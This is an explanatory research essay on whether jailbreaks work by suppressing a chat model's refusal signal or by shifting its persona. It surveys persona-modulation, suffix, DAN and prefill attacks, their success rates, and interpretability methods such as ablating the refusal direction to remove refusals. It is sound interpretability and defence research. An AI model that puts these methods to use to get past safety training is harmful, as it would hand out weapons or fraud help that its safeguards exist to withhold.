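# Do jailbreaks suppress refusal or change the model's persona? Two explanations compared

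## What are the two explanations, and what attacks must they explain?

A chat model is a large language model trained to converse and carry out requests. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further on conversations so that it follows instructions but declines some of them, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. The part of post-training that teaches the model to decline is called safety training, and a reply that declines is called a refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give help it would normally refuse.

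Researchers have offered two explanations of why jailbreaks work. According to the refusal-suppression account, a chat model has an internal signal that causes refusals, and a jailbreak succeeds by weakening it. According to the persona-shift account, a chat model always produces the words of some character, by default a helpful and scrupulous Assistant, and a jailbreak succeeds by shifting the model to a character who would comply. Many jailbreaks fit either explanation. Attacks that openly assign the model a character are a better test, because the persona-shift account should be strongest for them.

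### Persona attacks among the other jailbreaks

Jailbreaks come in several kinds, and an explanation that fits one kind may fail on another. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used three. An optimised suffix is a string of tokens, usually gibberish to people, that an algorithm finds by searching for text that makes the model more likely to comply. Persuasion rewrites the request using techniques people use to persuade each other, such as an appeal to authority. An adversarial template is a prewritten text into which the attacker inserts the request. Other attacks disguise the request in codes and ciphers.

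Persona-modulation attacks assign the model a character who is likely to comply with the harmful request. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write such attacks automatically for 43 categories of forbidden content, then tested them on three models. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 0.23% to 35.92% for the open model Vicuna-33B and from 1.40% to 61.03% for Anthropic's Claude 2. The true rates were probably higher, because the automatic judge missed about a third of the harmful answers in a hand-labelled sample.

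Success varied by category. The attacks did best on promoting xenophobia (96.30% across the three models), disinformation campaigns (82.96%) and sexism (80.74%). In these categories, the harmful content is what the character would say anyway, so playing the character is almost the same as complying with the request. By contrast, a model could play a chemist convincingly and still withhold instructions for making a drug. Shah and colleagues also note that success depends strongly on which character the attacker picks. We would expect this if adopting the character causes the model to comply, though a poorly chosen character may just make the prompt less effective.

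"Persona" here means the character the model speaks as. A model can also estimate who is talking to it, say a nurse or a bored teenager, and this estimate is the user persona. Someone who falsely claims to be a doctor is trying to change the user persona while the Assistant remains the speaker, whereas someone who tells the model to speak as a criminal is trying to change the model persona. But the two can affect each other. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users often made models drift away from the Assistant, although nobody had assigned the models another character.

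It is harder to say how well persona attacks work today than it was in 2023, because the recent large tests mix them with other techniques. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on Anthropic models and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. Six fixed disguises, one of them a well-known role-play template, together succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Persuasive rewriting, which includes role-play among its strategies, succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. The last figure comes from a later round with a different attacking model, which may explain some of the rise. Old role-play templates now almost never work on the two models tested with them, but newly written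 framings sometimes do.

Resistance to jailbreaks varies widely between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, combined 67 published and home-made techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. It classed an attack as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, four concerning weapons and one concerning cyberattacks. In July 2026, 385 of the 500 expert-guided attacks were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 231 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The report lists setting up a persona as an addition to an attack, separate from false claims of authority, but its counts are for combinations of techniques rather than individual ones.

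Neither test can show why an attack fails. Deployed systems often have separate filters that screen prompts and answers, and a filter can stop an attack that would have worked on the model alone. To choose between the two explanations, researchers need to look inside a model, and in practice they have done this with open-weight models that are smaller and older than the ones tested.

### How researchers read a model's activations

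Both explanations are claims about what happens inside the network, and researchers test them with the same few tools. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) defines most of these tools.

For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It works like a running account: each layer reads the current balance, computes something and adds the result. For the token at position $i$ passing through layer $l$,

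$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from this token and earlier ones, and $m$ is the contribution of a block that processes each token by itself.

The list at any one moment is an activation, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow $r$ in that space, and researchers look for directions along which a single property, such as refusal, gets stronger. Since the arrow's length doesn't matter, they scale it to one: $\hat r = r / \lVert r \rVert$. The projection of an activation $x$ measures how far it extends along that direction, $p = \hat r^{\top} x$. A large projection on the refusal direction means that the activation contains a lot of whatever that direction tracks.

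The usual way to find a direction is difference-in-means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and on a set of harmless ones, and picture the activations as two clouds of points. The arrow from the centre of the harmless cloud to the centre of the harmful cloud is

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Once researchers have the direction $r$, they can use it to change the model's activations as it runs. Steering adds a multiple of $r$ to the activation $x$, giving $x' = x + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation removes the activation's component along $r$, giving $x' = x - \hat r \hat r^{\top} x$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to unit length.

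For example, suppose activations have only two dimensions, and they average $(4, 1)$ on harmful requests and $(1, 1)$ on harmless ones. Then $r = (3, 0)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$. A new request with activation $(3, 5)$ has a projection of 3 onto $\hat r$. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ moves it to $(6, 5)$, and ablation moves it to $(0, 5)$. Neither changes the second number, which stands for everything else the model represents.

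Difference-in-means picks up anything that differs between the two sets of prompts, which complicates the whole debate. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in that the model is about to refuse them, so the resulting direction might track harmfulness, refusal, or a blend of the two.

Researchers try to separate these by choosing the token position at which they read the model's activations. Software wraps the user's request in a chat template, with a marker before the request that opens the user's turn and one or more markers after it that close that turn and open the Assistant's. Researchers can read activations at the request position, in practice the last token of the request, or at the assistant-start position, the template tokens just before the answer. Attention covers all earlier tokens, so the model has the whole request available at both positions,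 and the template tokens add nothing about what the user wants.

When Zhao and colleagues deleted the template tokens after the request, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100.0% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B. They take this as a sign that the model forms much of its refusal at those tokens. They also argue that the request position mainly carries harmfulness and the assistant-start position mainly carries refusal. But the deletion result alone has another possible explanation, because the tokens also mark where the Assistant starts to speak, and removing them could weaken that character along with the refusal.

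Lu and colleagues measure persona at a third place, averaging the activations over the tokens of the answer. By then the model has already begun to comply or refuse, so a difference in persona readings could partly reflect the text it has just written.

Studies also differ in how they measure the result of an attack. Zhao and colleagues search answers for stock refusal phrases. Arditi and colleagues also use a classifier to judge whether the answer is harmful, because an answer without a refusal phrase can still be incoherent or harmless. A fall in refusals is therefore only indirect evidence of harmful compliance, which means giving the harmful help requested.

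### The refusal-suppression account

This account began with *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed, without looking inside models, that safety training fails in two ways. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make refusing conflict sharply with the training for the other two aims. The second is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to read a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse it.

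The evidence for competing objectives came from attacks that Wei and colleagues designed and then altered. One family of prompts set rules that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, and GPT-4 then gave advice it would otherwise have withheld. When they reversed the rules, so that the prompt invited apologies and caveats, the model gave no forbidden answer to any prompt in the set. The attack therefore worked because of what the instructions said, rather than because the prompt was odd or long. They call this type of prompt "refusal suppression", whereas the account discussed here is a claim about a mechanism and covers many other types. An attack that works as designed is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it may seem, since several theories could have led to the same attack.

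Wei and colleagues also applied the idea to role-play. A widely shared jailbreak known as DAN gives the model a character to play. In their view, it works because it contains a dense set of instructions, which the model has learned to follow, and because it dictates how the answer must begin, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. In this explanation, the character matters only as a way to deliver instructions.

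The 2023 view remains a common starting point. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a prominent hypothesis but says the specific reasons for failure are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses combined attacks to test the mismatch part of the view. But "competing objectives" describes how a model came to be vulnerable without specifying what happens inside the model when one objective overrides another.

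In each of 13 open chat models, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction whose ablation stopped most refusals and whose addition made the model refuse harmless requests. If refusal depends on one direction, every successful jailbreak could work by suppressing it, however much the prompts differ. In its strongest form, the refusal-suppression account is that a prompt jailbreaks a model by lowering the projection on the refusal direction just before the answer starts, and that a suffix, a persuasive paragraph and an assigned character are three ways to do this. This claim is attractive because it is simple and the projection can be measured. But it goes beyond the initial evidence, since the prompts whose internal effect Arditi and colleagues analysed were optimised suffixes, which are gibberish and don't assign the model a character.

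### The persona-shift account

The persona explanation starts from pre-training. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to keep track of who is speaking and what such a person would say, so it learns to produce many characters. In the Anthropic post *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training preserves this ability and selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022.

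They state it more formally in the forum copy of the post, *the persona selection model*. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas. Each training conversation then acts as evidence, raising the weight of the personas that would have given that answer and lowering the others. What comes out is still a distribution, and the prompt conditions it further. One can write this last step as Bayes' rule:

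$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{persona}) \times P(\text{persona})$$

Here the final term is the weight each persona has after post-training. After safety training, most of that weight is on an Assistant who refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that fits some other persona so much better that it outweighs this Assistant's advantage. Marks and colleagues apply this to many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which the Assistant complies. These exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

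That example shows that a model's persona can shift while it still speaks as the Assistant, if its representation of what the Assistant is like changes. A persona-modulation attack is a plainer case because the prompt explicitly names another character as the speaker. In the strongest form of the persona-shift account, refusal comes from the Assistant's character, so no separate suppression is needed once another character is speaking. Lu and colleagues provide some evidence for the account from model internals. They identify a direction, the Assistant Axis, that separates the default Assistant from the average of many role-played characters, and they conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to their default persona.

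Marks and colleagues do not apply the persona account to every jailbreak. They doubt that a gibberish suffix makes the model treat the Assistant as a more compliant character. They suggest instead that such suffixes exploit "bugs" in the network, so that the model is still portraying the Assistant but doing it badly. Once the bug has forced an agreeable opening, the model keeps complying, because a speaker who has started to help will probably continue. Wei and colleagues had explained the effect of an agreeable opening in nearly the same way three years earlier, based on what is likely in pre-training text. Both accounts treat the model as a predictor that strongly favors consistent text, but they differ over whether the prompt changes the character.

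The choice between the two explanations depends largely on whether refusal is part of the Assistant's character or a separate mechanism. Marks and colleagues allow for either. One of their pictures of a post-trained model is a simulator of characters with an added content filter that every character's words must pass through. Such a filter would keep working when the character changed, so an attacker would have to disable it separately, much as the refusal-suppression account requires. They also cite studies that found a small share of internal features present only after post-training, some of them related to refusal. This fits a filter better than a trait inherited from characters in books, but the features could equally be how the model extends the Assistant's character.

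Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when given a document that begins to set out how to make a biological weapon. This resembles refusal, even though the document contains no user and no Assistant. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into whatever the model writes, which would make the result consistent with the persona explanation. But a trait that leaks into every document could also leak into every character the model is assigned, and then changing the character would not be enough to remove the refusal.

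## What would each explanation lead us to observe?

Both explanations could be right about the same jailbreak, because a change of persona could cause it by weakening the refusal signal. A persona attack could work in at least four ways, and the two explanations overlap on one of them.

### Four ways an attack could work

A toy model helps to keep the possibilities apart. Suppose a model refuses whenever

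$$g \times r > c$$

where $r$ is the projection on the refusal direction just before the answer, $g$ is how strongly the later layers let that signal affect the answer, and $c$ is how strongly everything else pushes towards complying. Say that a plain harmful request gives $r = 10$, $g = 1$ and $c = 6$, so the model refuses. Real networks are much messier, but in this model an attack has to change at least one of the three quantities to succeed.

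Under *direct suppression*, the attack lowers $r$ and the character is irrelevant. Wei and colleagues interpret the DAN jailbreak this way. If its dense instructions make the model comply, they should succeed about as often without the character.

Under *prevention*, the new character lowers $r$. A model speaking as a smuggler never builds a strong refusal signal, perhaps because a smuggler wouldn't refuse to answer a question about smuggling.

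Under *blocking*, the signal forms as usual and $r$ stays at 10, but the new character lowers $g$, so the signal doesn't reach the answer. Zhong and Li (2026) argue in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that a compliant persona blocks the signal this way in the late layers of two small open models.

Under *bypass*, the character changes what the model says without involving refusal. Both $r$ and $g$ keep their normal values, but $c$ rises because this character would say the harmful text next. The xenophobia attacks that worked so well in Shah and colleagues' study are plausible examples.

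The strong refusal-suppression account covers direct suppression and prevention, since a lower refusal projection explains the jailbreak in both. The strong persona-shift account covers prevention, blocking and bypass. Evidence for prevention therefore supports both accounts, while evidence for direct suppression counts against the strong persona-shift account, and evidence for blocking or bypass counts against the strong refusal-suppression account. A single attack could also combine several of these mechanisms.

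### What researchers should see in each case

In the predictions below, "normal" means the value for the same request without the attack.

| Observation | Direct suppression | Prevention | Blocking | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal projection before the answer | Low | Low | Normal in the layers where it forms | Normal |
| Harmfulness reading at the request | Normal, unless the prompt disguises the request | Normal | Normal | Normal |
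| Persona measures | Any shift is unrelated to success | Shifted, and refusal falls with the shift | Shifted, with refusal still present | Shifted, with refusal still present |
| Unrelated harmless questions | Usual content | Answers in character | Answers in character | Answers in character, perhaps with unrequested harmful content |
| Holding refusal at normal | Refusal returns | Refusal returns | No change | No change |
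| Restoring the Assistant | No change | Refusal returns, if the edit comes early enough | Refusal returns | Refusal returns |

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) bases part of a jailbreak detector on the idea that successful jailbreaks should align less with the refusal direction than ordinary prompts do. But a low refusal reading can't show whether the jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal directly or a changed persona prevented it from forming. The signal could also form normally before the persona erases it in the last few layers, and a researcher who read only those layers would mistake this blocking for direct suppression.

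The detector measures alignment as the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction, which is the projection onto that direction divided by the activation's length. A long role-play prompt that made activations longer could therefore lower the cosine without changing the projection.

The harmfulness reading is the least useful for telling the four apart, because a model could recognise that a request is harmful and still comply under any of them. A low reading would suggest that the attack had hidden what the request was about, which neither explanation requires.

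Persona measures are weak evidence on their own because almost any role-play prompt should shift them. If jailbreaks suppress refusal directly, a model could talk like a pirate but comply only because its refusal was suppressed. Comparing attacks that produce similar persona shifts but differ in success is more informative, as is changing only the character while keeping the instructions the same.

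Unrelated harmless questions help distinguish the two explanations because they give the model nothing to refuse. A researcher might leave the attack prompt in place and ask how to boil an egg. If the prompt only suppresses refusal, the content of the answer should be normal. If it has changed the model's persona, the new persona should show in the answer. A bigoted persona, for example, might add a bigoted remark that nobody asked for, which would be good evidence of a persona change.

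*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, at the start of a conversation, models with an assigned persona followed more harmful requests than the same models without one, but also refused more benign requests. If the personas had weakened refusal in general, the models would have refused fewer requests of both kinds. The result fits better with personas changing which requests the model refuses, although it doesn't show how they do so.

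Blocking and bypass predict similar results in most rows of the table. One way to distinguish them is to raise the refusal projection well above normal. If a character has blocked the signal completely ($g = 0$), no increase in an early layer will restore refusal, though adding the signal after the block might. Under bypass, a large enough increase in either place should outweigh the character's influence. A partial block would be harder to distinguish from bypass.

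### Why a change that causes compliance may not explain an attack

Researchers often begin by editing the model directly. They remove the refusal direction, or add a persona vector, and the model complies. This shows that the edit can cause compliance, but a real attack may cause it through a different change in the model.

The missing step is mediation, in which a cause changes something, called a mediator, that in turn changes the outcome. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to parts of a language model in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, and they explain it with a medical example. A drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. To measure the drug's effect apart from the aspirin's, we have to compare patients with and without the drug while holding aspirin use fixed.

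Here the attack is the drug and the refusal projection is the aspirin. Let $Y(a, m)$ be the rate of harmful compliance when the attack is present ($a = 1$) or absent ($a = 0$) and the mediator has the value $m$. Let $M_1$ be the mediator's value under the attack and $M_0$ its value without it. The attack's total effect splits into two parts:

$$Y(1, M_1) - Y(0, M_0) = \underbrace{Y(1, M_1) - Y(1, M_0)}_{\text{through the mediator}} + \underbrace{Y(1, M_0) - Y(0, M_0)}_{\text{by other routes}}$$

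*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the first part the natural indirect effect and the second the natural direct effect. Both depend on $Y(1, M_0)$, the outcome when the attack is present but the mediator has the value it would have had without the attack. Nobody can observe this outcome in a patient, but in a language model a researcher can run the same request with and without the attack, then copy the mediator's value from the run without the attack into the run with it.

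So the test is to run the attack, hold the proposed mediator at its normal value, and see whether refusal returns. For the refusal projection, the edit is

$$x' = x + (p_0 - \hat r^{\top} x)\,\hat r$$

where $x$ is the activation under the attack and $p_0$ is the projection for the same request without it. The edit sets the refusal component to $p_0$ and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Suppose an attack raises harmful compliance from 5% to 80%, and this edit brings it down to 20%. Then 60 of the 75 added points went through the refusal projection.

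The same test works for persona, with the projection on the Assistant Axis as the mediator. Lu and colleagues' related tool, activation capping, clamps activations along that axis only when they leave their normal range, so it is not quite the same as returning each one to its value without the attack.

Prevention is the best explanation if holding the refusal signal at its normal level and restoring the Assistant persona each work separately. We need both results to reach that conclusion. Holding the signal at normal should also work under direct suppression, so we couldn't tell from that result alone whether the persona mattered. Restoring the persona should also work under blocking and bypass, which leaves open whether the refusal signal fell.

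### How a restoration test can mislead

The first problem is that almost any disturbance might break a jailbreak. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied prefill attacks, which force the model's answer to begin with agreeable words and don't involve a character. When Kwon replaced the activation at the start of the answer with the average activation for harmful requests, a small Qwen model went back to refusing every time. But the average activation for benign requests worked just as well, so the edit disrupted the attack without restoring anything specific to harm.

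Narrower edits provided better evidence because they restored much more refusal than random edits of the same length. Adding only a direction that separates harmful from benign requests raised refusal to 48%, compared with 14% for random directions. Kwon then added the average difference between the model's state when it refused and its state under the attack. This restored refusal to 74% on new prompts, while a random vector restored none.

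After an edit restores refusal, the model should also still answer harmless requests. Otherwise, the edit may simply be making it refuse everything. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) restored refusal under role-play prompts, but one of their edits raised refusals of harmless requests by 87.4 percentage points in Google's Gemma 2 9B.

Copying too much can also mislead. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that an activation from a late layer carries the results of every earlier layer. If a researcher copies the whole activation from a normal refusal into an attack, they probably copy the Assistant's character along with the refusal signal, so the edit above changes only one component.

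The direction of copying also affects what an experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish putting normal activations into a disrupted run, which tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, from putting disrupted activations into a normal run, which tests whether the original activations were necessary. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) copied attention outputs at the template tokens from successful suffix attacks into failed ones, which made the failed attack succeed in most of 300 pairs. Activations from a real attack were thus sufficient to cause compliance, which is better evidence than an artificial vector would give. The experiment doesn't show which property of those activations mattered.

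A failed restoration is also ambiguous. Suppose refusal requires both a strong refusal signal and the model to be speaking as the Assistant, and an attack removes both. Restoring only one won't bring refusal back, so a researcher who tests them separately could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an AND circuit, where the output depends on both inputs being present.

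*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a similar pattern. A strong persona attack succeeded 97.0% of the time against the open model Mistral 7B. Amplifying the refusal direction reduced this to 77.0%, removing a persona direction reduced it to 96.0%, and doing both reduced it to 5.0%. Testing one edit at a time would have made the persona direction look almost irrelevant.

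This comes close to a mediation test under a real persona attack, but it differs in two important ways. Their persona direction is the average change that the role-play text makes to a harmful prompt, so it may include the effect of instructions as well as character. They also amplified refusal instead of holding it at its normal level. In the toy model, amplification can restore refusal even when the attack never lowered the refusal signal. Suppose the character leaves $r$ at 10 but lowers $g$ to 0.4. The product is 4, below the threshold of 6, so the model complies. Holding $r$ at 10 changes nothing, but amplifying it to 20 raises the product to 8, and the model refuses.

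Their results also show that restoring a refusal phrase doesn't always make an answer harmless. In Falcon-Mamba 7B, a model that does not use attention, amplifying refusal made 169 of 200 answers open with a disclaimer, up from 13. The judge model still rated 30.0% of the answers harmful, because some opened with a disclaimer and then gradually returned to helping with the request. Bosco and Srinivasan think the persona regains its influence as the model writes. If so, an edit applied only just before the answer begins could miss part of the persona's effect.

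### Why a small cosine does not rule out cancellation

The easiest way to look for a link between persona and refusal is to compare their directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. How much a persona vector cancels refusal depends on the vector's length as well as this cosine. Zhong and Li found cosines of about −0.2 and −0.3, which aren't enough to support their conclusion that their persona vector couldn't be suppressing refusal by direct cancellation.

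Take a refusal component of 10 in a model that refuses above 6. Adding a persona vector $v$ changes the component to

$$p' = p + \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the persona vector and the refusal direction. With a length of 10 and a cosine of −0.2, the vector lowers the component by 2, to 8, and the model still refuses. With a length of 25 and the same cosine, it lowers the component by 5, to 5, and refusal fails. Any length of 20 or more would be enough.

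A small cosine alone therefore does not rule out cancellation, but the arithmetic does not show that cancellation is what happened. The vector of length 25 also moves the activation about 24.5 units at right angles to the refusal direction, and that much larger movement might be what makes the model comply.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher can remove the persona vector's component along the refusal direction and add only the remainder to the model's activations. If the model still complies, the persona vector didn't need to cancel the refusal signal directly at that layer. The researcher would still need to measure the refusal projection in later layers, because the remainder could weaken the refusal signal there.

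The sign of the cosine matters as much as its size, since a persona vector with a positive cosine would strengthen the refusal component instead of cancelling it. Bosco and Srinivasan found that the sign varied with the model and with where they measured it, so a cosine from one model doesn't reliably predict the cosine in another.

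## Does one direction control refusal?

The refusal-suppression account would be simplest if a single direction controlled refusal, because researchers could then explain a jailbreak by how much it reduces the model's activation along that direction. The main evidence for a single direction comes from Arditi and colleagues, who switched refusal off or on in 13 open chat models by editing one direction. Later studies found other directions that also control refusal, so measuring only one may miss part of a jailbreak's effect.

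### Finding the direction

The 13 models have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and come from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. For each model, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in means for each combination of layer and template token after the request. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions.

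They compared the candidates on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. Writing out full answers for each candidate would have been slow, so they looked only at the first token. Each model starts its refusals in one or two stock ways, and if $P$ is the total probability of those opening tokens, the refusal score is

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

which is positive when the model is more likely than not to refuse. They chose the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest average score on harmful instructions. It also had to push the average score on harmless instructions above zero when added, and ablating it had to leave predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged. Finally, they excluded the last 20% of layers, where a direction might only block particular words such as "I".

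These rules select a direction that turns refusal on and off, so we would expect it to do so on the instructions used to choose it. The more notable results are that every model had such a direction and that it also worked on new instructions. Some directions met the rules by a wider margin than others. Adding the direction raised the average score on harmless instructions to 7.681 in Llama 3 8B but only to 0.126, a refusal probability of about 53%, in Llama 3 70B.

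Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect, and they warn that it could represent something else, such as harm or danger. They also looked for it in four base models, which have had no post-training and refuse much less than chat models. In these models too, activations had a high cosine similarity with the direction on harmful instructions and a low one on harmless instructions. Post-training seems to have connected an existing representation to refusal. That representation may be closer to harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues treat as separate from refusal.

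### Removing and adding the direction

Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every layer and every token position. If they did it only once, later layers could write the direction back. They can get exactly the same effect by editing the model's weights. For each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, they use

$$W' = W - \hat r \hat r^{\top} W$$

so that no part of the model can write along $\hat r$. To add the direction, they edit only the layer it came from.

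They tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the models normally refused. Refusals fell and harmful answers rose across the models. For Llama 3 8B, they report that the share of answers with a refusal phrase dropped from 95% to 1%, and the share that a classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%. The difference between the 1% and the 15% comes from answers that neither refuse nor help. When they asked an edited Llama 3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it gave evidence that the Earth is round.

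Adding the direction made models refuse a separate set of 100 harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous, so the edit produced a reason for refusing as well as the opening words of a refusal.

Ablation left most other abilities intact. Scores on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1% on average, although Qwen 7B dropped from 48.1 to 41.8 on a mathematics test. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. When given a TruthfulQA question about why the government hides the fact that UFOs are alien ships, Llama 3 8B normally rejects the premise, but after ablation it suggested reasons for the secrecy. Correcting a user and refusing a user may depend on some of the same mechanisms.

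Arditi and colleagues also checked informally whether the edit changed Llama 3 8B's character. Its answers to harmless instructions were nearly indistinguishable from the original model's, and often identical. When they listed five requests and asked which it should reject, the edited model still picked out the harmful ones, though its reasons were incoherent. It also still described itself as an Assistant that refuses, though it had mostly stopped refusing. This suggests that a model can lose refusal without taking on a new character, but the evidence is a few example answers, with no measurement of persona.

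Ablating the direction did not always make a model give harmful answers. On a different set of 159 requests, the edited Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). With Llama 2's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, the figure was 4.4%, so something other than the ablated direction was keeping most of the answers harmless. The edited Qwen 7B still gave harmful answers to 75.5% of the requests under the same prompt, so the prompt's wording doesn't fully explain the drop. The models seem to differ in how they use such instructions, and Llama 2 may have another mechanism through which instructions lead to safe answers.

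### What an adversarial suffix does to the direction

In these experiments, researchers edited the direction themselves. To see whether a jailbreak prompt also changes it, Arditi and colleagues generated 100 optimised suffixes and chose one that worked on many requests to Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one alone, with this suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length.

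The paper measures the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction at the last token before the answer. The similarity was high for harmful instructions without a suffix and stayed high with random suffixes, so adding random text alone doesn't lower it. With the optimised suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

They then looked for the source of the fall among the model's attention heads, the units within a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They projected each head's output onto the refusal direction and selected the eight heads that contributed most to it on harmful instructions. These heads normally attend mainly to the request, but when the optimised suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. A head's attention weights add up to one, so more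 attention to the suffix leaves less for the request, even though the request is still available to the model.

This would be direct suppression, with no character involved. The evidence is correlational, because Arditi and colleagues didn't restore the direction during the attack to see whether refusal came back. It also covers only one suffix in one small model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* later added causal evidence, from a copying experiment, that attention outputs matter, but again only for suffixes.

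Arditi and colleagues did not include persona attacks in this internal analysis. They mention the idea that some jailbreaks work by changing the Assistant's persona, and they include human-written "Do Anything Now" templates, the family that DAN belongs to, in a comparison of success rates. The templates almost never worked on Llama 2. On Qwen 72B they raised harmful answers from 8.5% to 42.2%, which would have provided plenty of successful attacks to examine. But the researchers report only how often the templates worked, so we can't tell from their results whether the templates lowered the refusal signal.

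A long role-play prompt could reduce the same heads' attention to the request just because it contains a lot of other text. To test whether the character matters, a researcher could compare prompts of similar length and with similar instructions, with and without a character, and measure how much the heads attend to the request in each.

### Other directions that control refusal

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They repeatedly adjusted a random vector, rather than subtracting averages, until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

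Ablating the resulting directions did less damage. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. Some of the loss that Arditi and colleagues saw may therefore come from using a direction that includes things other than refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. Each region is a cone, built from $N$ basis directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another:

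$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

A cone with two basis directions contains both of them and every direction between them. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested them by ablation. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. But the larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly, especially in smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped beyond four dimensions.

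Many directions may control refusal without each being a separate mechanism. Ablating one direction leaves the projection on a direction at right angles to it unchanged at that point in the network, but can change it in later layers, because each layer computes its output from the whole activation. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating a direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction reduced the model's alignment with the difference-in-means direction in later layers, and vice versa.

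They therefore used a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. They trained new directions to meet this condition as closely as possible and found several that still controlled refusal better than random vectors, although each additional direction was generally weaker.

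In Gemma 2 2B, harmful compliance rose as Wollschläger and colleagues ablated more of the independent directions, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers produced no such increase. If the independent directions were only different views of one signal, ablating several should add little to ablating one, so this is good evidence that they contribute different things to refusal, at least in that model. Their contributions could still feed into one later decision. The method may also miss some mechanisms, because the researchers trained every direction on example answers they had produced with the original difference-in-means direction.

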